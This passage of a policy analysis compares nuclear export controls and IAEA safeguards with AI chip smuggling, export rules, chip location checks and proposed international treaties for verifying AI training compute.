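The comparison of six years with two is weaker evidence for this than it looks. States often seek help because their own industry is weak, as Montgomery notes, so Pakistan might have been slower than average with any design. Libya may also have wanted its programme mainly as something to bargain away. North Korea fits the argument badly, because it chose the better of Khan's two designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, which left far fewer foreign orders to notice. Montgomery replies that North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not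 make it happen sooner.

Although their conclusions differ, Kemp and Montgomery both think that a capable state does better by developing a simple centrifuge than by buying a complicated one. The network left a trail because its customers wanted to avoid that development work, and a state that did the work itself would leave much less of one. Montgomery expects even new manufacturing methods to leave some trail, because a state that 3-D printed its centrifuge parts would still have to order special steel powder unless it could make that too. Export controls on centrifuges therefore work best against states that are impatient or have little industry of their own.

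### How many AI chips have reached China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Estimates of how many reached China anyway are very uncertain. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.

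Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period to the end of 2025 and counts computing power instead of chips. Its median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, close to the low end of that range, and the rest of the median estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

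A later estimate is higher. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be about 1 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, assuming each draws 0.9 to 1.45 kilowatts, roughly the range for recent data centres.

Trade records provide a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on eight-H100 servers at about $300,000 per server, it would have bought about 85,000 chips. Two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly, so the gap does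 not prove smuggling, but a gap this large is hard to explain as a clerical difference. This comparison of two records that should agree is the closest thing in chip oversight to a uranium balance.

If Epoch's median is right, smuggled chips supplied about a third of the computing power inside China but were only about 3 percent of what chip companies had sold worldwide. For a government trying to stay ahead of China, smuggling on that scale is serious but doesn't eliminate the lead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, against about 20 million sold worldwide. But a government trying to stop every training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would already have failed, because even 290,000 H100s working together could finish one in about ten days.

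### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six investigations of chip smuggling. The statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes it as one of Nvidia's biggest customers in South-East Asia. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

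The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to it. That month American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

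On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to a case they had opened in March against a co-founder and a sales manager of a large American server manufacturer. They allege that Shao used companies he controlled to hide that servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. No court has yet tested these allegations. The co-founder is awaiting trial, and the other two are fugitives.

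Megaspeed became widely known in November because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese spy. He resigned less than a week after the relationship became public, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring him back on 23 November, a day after President Trump called for his return.

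The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Singapore's government says its inquiry into Alice Huang is not about espionage. Members of Congress from both parties are nevertheless investigating. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary had complained about the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed.

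Accounts differ on how the case moved between departments. Grunewald, citing press reports, says that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials to ask about the investigation after Singapore detained Alice Huang, and that the Justice Department then took over. The joint statement describes the handover as the normal next step after the inspection and says that some public reporting was inaccurate.

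In this case, investigators could learn a lot from one company, which helps chip oversight. They could start with Nvidia's sales records, and Nvidia could cut off a customer within weeks. Khan's suppliers were scattered over several continents, and connecting them took years of spying. But because chip sales are so concentrated, enforcement depends on a company that earns money from every sale and has direct access to the president, access that no maker of centrifuge valves ever had.

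### Export rules and location checks

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, began considering licences case by case for chips up to the H200's performance. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so licensed sales on that scale would give China more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Two senators said in November that Nvidia had reportedly received approval for hundreds of thousands.

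The bureau issued another rule after Huang's resignation, and Nanos and colleagues expect further restrictions. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over chips and strictly enforcing the controls, but calls a middle course more likely than either. Nuclear export rules developed similarly, with governments tightening them after finding Iraq's secret programme and again after exposing Khan.

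Many American policymakers now want chips to help prove where they are. In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. Leaving aside disputed territory in the South China Sea, the nearest Chinese province with large towns is Hainan, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in a Chinese data centre. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

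No such check existed for centrifuges, so an inspector had to visit the machine, whereas a government could check every connected chip each day. But a chip that stops responding may have moved, broken or been switched off by its owner. The check also shows only where a chip is, not who is using it, so servers in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, so even a perfect location check would leave much of the problem in place.

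The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software for these checks. In October 2026, Tavenner was still asking how practical the methods would be and how much they would cost.

### What carries over from centrifuge parts

Sastry and colleagues point out that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of most controlled nuclear equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Regulators could record nearly every advanced chip by working with a few factories, which was never possible with centrifuge parts.

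Even a single supplier can lose track of its product. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found that TSMC had made the silicon inside, although American rules forbade TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC reported the finding to the American government and cut off the customer involved. TechInsights identified the chip's origin by examining the chip itself, much as inspectors use swipe samples in enrichment plants, but by then a large number of chips had left the factory.

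The number of buyers is the bigger difference. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, by October 2025, according to a company disclosure that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped about 800,000 in one quarter of 2026. Banks, universities, hospitals and film studios all have innocent reasons to order AI chips, while few people have an innocent reason to order thousands of rotor tubes in the dimensions of a P-2 centrifuge. AI chips also give off no radiation that a port could screen for.

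Khan's customers were held back by a lack of know-how, which would do little to hold back Chinese buyers of AI chips. A P-1 rotor is one part of a centrifuge that may never spin properly, and Libya could not use the thousands of parts it had without the rest. A server full of AI chips is a finished commercial product with manuals and standard software, and Chinese engineers are among the best in the world at using it. Seizing one consignment helped to end Libya's programme. Each AI server that gets through adds to the total, however, and seizing 10,000 chips would reduce that total by only about 1.5 percent, based on Epoch's median estimate.

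The only part of Montgomery's argument that still holds is that smuggling leaves a trail. Investigators have used serial numbers, sales records and trade statistics to reconstruct a lot of chip smuggling, but usually after the chips arrived. That delay was tolerable with centrifuges because buyers needed years to get the machines working, whereas a chip can be training a model within days.

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get without them. They think AI has no such input. They also argue that chip controls give buyers a reason to develop substitutes, so the most a government can gain is time. If open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, governments will have less reason to acquire controlled chips.

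The record supports the claims about substitutes and time. It gives less support to the claim about exclusion, because controls can make an input scarce without cutting it off. Chinese companies have paid smugglers and rented chips abroad because they couldn't buy enough openly. A country short of chips can still train a large model, but it can train fewer of them and run fewer copies.

### When an older chip is good enough

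China's own chips are the obvious substitute. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need has also limited production. If each chip did half the work of an H100, making 400,000 would have added the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in a year, compared with 2 million from Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

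On these figures, Kemp's warning does not yet apply to the leading AI chips. Kemp was writing about a centrifuge from around 1960 that remained good enough, because the enrichment needed for a bomb stayed at about 5,360 SWU while ordinary workshops got better. Leading AI chips improve every year or two, so a country that learns to make today's best chip in 2032 will be making a six-year-old design.

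The warning applies much sooner to a model of fixed ability. Kessler's lower figure of 200,000 chips, again at half the speed of an H100, would equal 100,000 H100s, enough in principle for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. In practice, Huawei's customers each own only some of the chips, and Epoch says frequent defects make large training runs difficult. But if better methods cut the computation needed 23-fold in three years, a 29-day run producing the same ability would need only about 9,000 of these chips, or roughly sixteen days' production. That run would depend little on smuggled chips or American licences.

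Most other countries could not follow China in making their own AI chips. Kemp's twenty countries could develop centrifuges with small teams and machine tools, while an advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion and needs equipment from a handful of firms. But a country would not need its own factory if a manufacturer outside the controls would sell it chips. Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, so it has few to spare. If that changes, other governments could buy AI chips without dealing with Nvidia, TSMC or the American licensing office.

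Kemp's remedy is also harder to apply to AI. Most states have never tried to build a bomb, so diplomats could focus on the few that wanted one and their reasons for wanting it. Nearly every government wants AI chips, mostly for hospitals, offices and businesses, and no treaty or security guarantee will remove that demand.

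## AI treaty proposals modelled on nuclear safeguards

A treaty could limit what governments do with their AI chips, even though they would still want them. Researchers have drafted several such treaties, or inspection systems for them, borrowing heavily from nuclear practice.

In 2023 Baker proposed using mechanisms built into chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues outlined a permanent AI inspectorate after studying 33 arms control treaties. Naci Cankaya's 2026 draft addresses the narrower problem of how one country could check the work of a rival's data centre without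 either side learning the other's secrets.

| Design | What states or operators declare | What inspectors check | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | AI chips and the machines that make them | Random samples of chips and the logs they keep | Left to the treaty |
| MIRI draft | Clusters above 16 H100s; training runs above 10²² FLOP | Chips, code, data and researchers | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Data that operators volunteer | The largest sites, and any with unusual activity | None given |
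| Cankaya | A short description of each job | Randomly chosen results, by repeating the work | Left to the treaty |

### Declaring and counting chips

The MIRI draft would give each state 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Each state would submit a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Older treaties contain similar rules. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their long-range nuclear weapons.

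Baker describes how inspectors could check such a register. They would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. They would also count the chips in server rooms, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits to stop anyone moving chips ahead of them. This is close to how inspectors counted centrifuges in Iran, and it would show much the same thing, namely how many machines are at the declared sites and whether any have gone missing.

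Unregistered chips are harder to deal with. MIRI's researchers think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. They still set the limit at 16, because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft relies on sales records, police work and informants to find clusters too small for satellites to spot. Member states would offer the informants asylum.

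Andersson Sundén and colleagues would begin by continuously monitoring electricity, chip exports and cloud use, with inspections as a backstop. They take the idea partly from the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, which has 337 facilities around the world. Baker notes that this system detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But few other events resemble a nuclear explosion, whereas an AI network would have to deal with false alarms from electricity data.

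Their argument for a permanent inspectorate is based on what earlier negotiators chose. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time, and bilateral treaties only 5 percent. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures show what governments have been willing to accept, but not which arrangement caught more cheating.

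The two designs differ most on who can order the inspection of a suspected site. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would have to agree unanimously. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. If the council agreed, the inspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. MIRI's researchers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, both countries would also run their own intelligence efforts, with access to all the treaty's data, so blocking an inspection would at least arouse suspicion.

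Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states seldom demand an inspection of a country with a powerful protector. This would remove the protector's effective veto but make false alarms more harmful, since each one could send inspectors to an innocent site.

### Baker's case for optimism

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those governments have already overcome in nuclear arms control. He expects governments to worry about secrets, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that states have let foreign inspectors work close to secret centrifuge designs. He estimates that the cost, another likely worry, would be tolerable. Governments will also lack laws and precedents,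 but he argues they could build these up by starting with a limited system.

The argument depends on researchers developing an affordable way to check chips without exposing what is on them, and on governments setting up a modest inspection system before they need a strong one.

Baker supports this with the record of nuclear verification. The strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, American and Russian arms limits, and test bans have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had major failures. By one count he cites, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none obtained them while still a member.

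This is encouraging, but few states have tested the strongest systems. Baker acknowledges that the Additional Protocol is nearly untested against secret plants, and that neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to far exceed its limits.

His cost estimate compares AI inspections with the IAEA's work in three ways:

- The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in the field, while the world had somewhere between 100 and 1,000 large data centres.
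- Its inspectors examined roughly 140,000 items a year. AI inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips.
- Interruptions to nuclear plants cost about 0.002 percent of the world's economic output. Interruptions to data centres would cost about 0.006 percent.

The number of chips comes from a standard sampling formula:

checks needed = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

*N* is the number of chips in the world, *M* is the number a violator would need, and *p* is the desired chance of catching at least one of those *M* chips. Baker set *p* at 90 percent and, to be cautious, set *N* at 2.5 billion, far more than existed. He assumed that a violator would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year.

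About 80 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. With 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025, the formula gives about 460,000 checks a year, still within Baker's range. But if better methods reduced the computation needed for the same ability 23-fold in three years, inspectors would need more than 10 million checks a year, even if nobody built another chip. Baker's estimate therefore holds for a treaty on very large training runs, but a treaty meant to keep AI below a fixed level of ability would need more checks each year.

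Inspectors' pay is another expense, which Baker's comparison leaves out. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Checking what chips compute

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, and Baker finds no nuclear precedent for checking that. An inspector at an enrichment plant can take a sample and learn how far the operator has enriched the uranium without learning how the centrifuges work. The most direct way to find out what chips are being used to train is to look at the code, data and weights, which the owner most wants to protect.

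Baker points out that inspectors under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. This shows that governments can tolerate foreign inspectors close to their secrets. Covers wouldn't solve the problem of inspecting AI, because inspectors can learn almost nothing about a computation that is hidden from them.

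The MIRI draft allows highly intrusive oversight. Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing.

Other researchers are looking for less intrusive methods. In 2023 Baker suggested that chips could keep a log of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that could back each other up. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

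The sensor approach comes closest to material accountancy. The operator declares what the chips did during a period, and a secured computer repeats parts of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine. Inspectors then estimate the chips' total computation from the power readings, and the declared jobs must add up to that amount. This would fill part of the gap left by a balance of chip-hours, because a company could no longer report a secret training run as work for customers without inventing customer jobs that produced the right results.

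Measurement error would matter here as it does in large enrichment plants. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If the power-based estimate were 5 percent too low, the operator could hide 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 60 times MIRI's limit.

Cankaya's draft tries to protect secrets by using glass fibre connections. Rivals don't trust each other's chips, so their computers never connect electronically. A passive splitter divides the light carrying each result out of the data centre and sends a copy to a small computer owned by the inspecting country. That computer calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The operator checks every message before it leaves, so inspectors can't use their computer to smuggle anything out.

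The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the original input and the model's weights to a sealed room inside the data centre, where both sides' computers repeat the calculation. If the new result has the same hash and the work was allowed, only a signed message confirming this leaves the room.

A small number of random checks can put a low limit on the share of results that break the rules. If that share is *q*, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when *q* ≈ 3/*n*. So 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of results break the rules, and 10,000 lower that limit to 0.03 percent. To rule out 10²⁴ hidden FLOP in a year with the same confidence at the site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 3,800 clean checks, or about ten a day.

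That last figure holds only if the sample covers everything the chips did. Cankaya's checks cover results that leave the building, but a secret training run need not send anything out until it is finished, so inspectors would also need power readings or something similar. Repeating the work must also give exactly the same result, which doesn't always happen on AI chips.

Cankaya designed the scheme mainly for inference. Repeating a stretch of ordinary training could occupy the whole data centre, because all the chips work together. Distributed training is harder to find, but it might be easier to check when declared, since inspectors could repeat the work of one group of chips that had run separately for a while.

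None of the technical methods is ready to use against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers solve a list of engineering problems, and say that many of the devices do not yet exist. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari also thinks governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

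*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment. It proposes special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could run tests without exposing private data. It concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware and others after large investments. It rates the prospects as much worse for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, because governments would resist inspections of them.

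In the meantime, the MIRI draft proposes cruder options. Inspectors could require slow cables between chips, since ordinary training moves far more data between them than inference does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. An inspector can confirm that a machine is off without learning any secrets, but the owner loses the use of it.

### Moving thresholds and old models

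The MIRI draft would ban most of the research behind algorithmic progress. Members would prohibit or closely control work on better general training methods, on training outside monitored sites and on more efficient chips. MIRI's researchers assume that, without these restrictions, the computation needed for a given ability would fall to a third of its level each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, when inspectors would have to search for home computers.

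The nuclear model for the ban is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about bomb-making secret from the moment anyone creates it. Governments already dominated nuclear research, but AI research is much more widespread. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. They propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, but concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice. AI models now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so interviews with staff would reveal less than they once would have.

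*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adjustable threshold instead. A panel of experts would lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. This is more practical than banning research, but the panel could respond only to improvements it knew about.

The MIRI draft also lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. A lasting change would need both American and Chinese approval. Baker recommends updating any threshold as methods improve, but doesn't say how. The approaches he and his colleagues described in 2025 cover only the use of thousands of chips for months, so they would miss a run that better methods had made much smaller.

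A treaty can deal with past training more simply by accepting it. The MIRI draft allows existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but limits any further training of them to 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore not have to reconstruct what developers did before the treaty took effect, whereas in South Africa they needed a balance sheet of uranium for earlier years.

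A cheat could still pass off a new model as an old one. Governments could make this harder by recording a hash of every existing model on the treaty's first day and treating any model without a recorded hash as new. Neither Baker's methods nor Cankaya's would reveal anything about training done before the equipment was installed. For that period, the monitoring network of Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have electricity records at most.

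Released weights are the weakest point in all four designs. MIRI's researchers accept that nobody can stop people using models that are already public, and hope that the limit on further training will keep those models from improving much. The limit would prohibit some important cases, such as turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1, which took roughly 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming it ran at the same speed as DeepSeek's main training run.

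Distillation by retraining an open model of V3's design on Alibaba's exchanges with Claude would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP and require approval. But 16 H100s could do it in about four months, and a cluster that small would not be on any register. The other treaty designs do even less about released weights, because they monitor large sites. AI Frontiers adds that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available, so the number of public models is likely to keep growing until a treaty takes effect.

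MIRI's researchers also admit that inference is much harder to check than training. They considered this acceptable because it seemed that running the models of August 2025 could not contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have since become far more capable, so a treaty written now would need stronger controls on how people use them.

### Political conditions

Governments built the nuclear system over decades, often after something had gone wrong. The IAEA dates from 1957, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and similar small facilities. It extended them to more kinds of plant during the 1960s, and to all declared nuclear material in most member states in the early 1970s. The agency did not look systematically for secret plants until inspectors discovered in 1991 how much they had missed in Iraq. Rafael Grossi, quoted by Baker, later compared Iraq's effect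 on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety.

Baker blames the long delay on assumptions that became outdated. Diplomats in the 1970s expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, and thought few states could build everything needed for a bomb programme. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason if its drafters assume that dangerous training will always need thousands of chips.

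Baker and colleagues suggest that a disaster or near miss involving AI could make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 did. It might, but governments would also need to have a treaty design ready by then.

The nuclear system also rested on a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from five nuclear-armed states to pursue disarmament. The five also offered to accept inspections of their own civil plants. Baker reports that this offer was critical in calming fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

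The MIRI draft offers a different exchange. Members could buy AI chips and keep using existing models, while countries outside the treaty normally could not buy chips. The United States and China would give up frontier training like every other member. This is more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons. But only the United States and China would start with a vote on the council, and the draft concedes that the United States would lose its technological lead. MIRI's researchers also acknowledge that governments do not currently want such a treaty.

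Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but could not easily join a treaty led by China. Nuclear safeguards offer a possible model for including it. Taiwan doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

Good verification hasn't been enough to keep treaties in force. Baker ranks New START's verification system among the strongest, but the pandemic halted inspections in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. An earlier treaty banning intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing one, even though American monitoring had probably worked as intended. When inspectors detect cheating, governments still have to agree on how to respond.

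*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who has the authority to decide, how safety works in each field, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A government that sees itself in such a race has little reason to invite a rival's inspectors into its data centres.

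Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful on the question of authority. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a powerful model. The harm from a release comes later, through the people who use the model. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, so treaty designers who copy nuclear safeguards could easily overlook the release decision. Chip registers and limits on training would leave that decision with the company.

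Gibbons's criticism weakens the race metaphor more than it weakens the idea of inspections. Baker responds to doubts about inspections by arguing that a weak system can prepare the way for a strong one. After Iraq, the IAEA could begin taking environmental samples almost immediately because its existing agreements allowed it. The Additional Protocol gave it wider powers, but each state had to accept the protocol separately, and some still haven't.

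AI rules are at a much earlier stage than nuclear safeguards. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers reported. Governments could start by inspecting the few companies that train the largest models to check these reports. They should let the inspectors adopt new methods and lower thresholds without negotiating another treaty. The IAEA had about twenty years between its first full safeguards agreements and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changed in that time.
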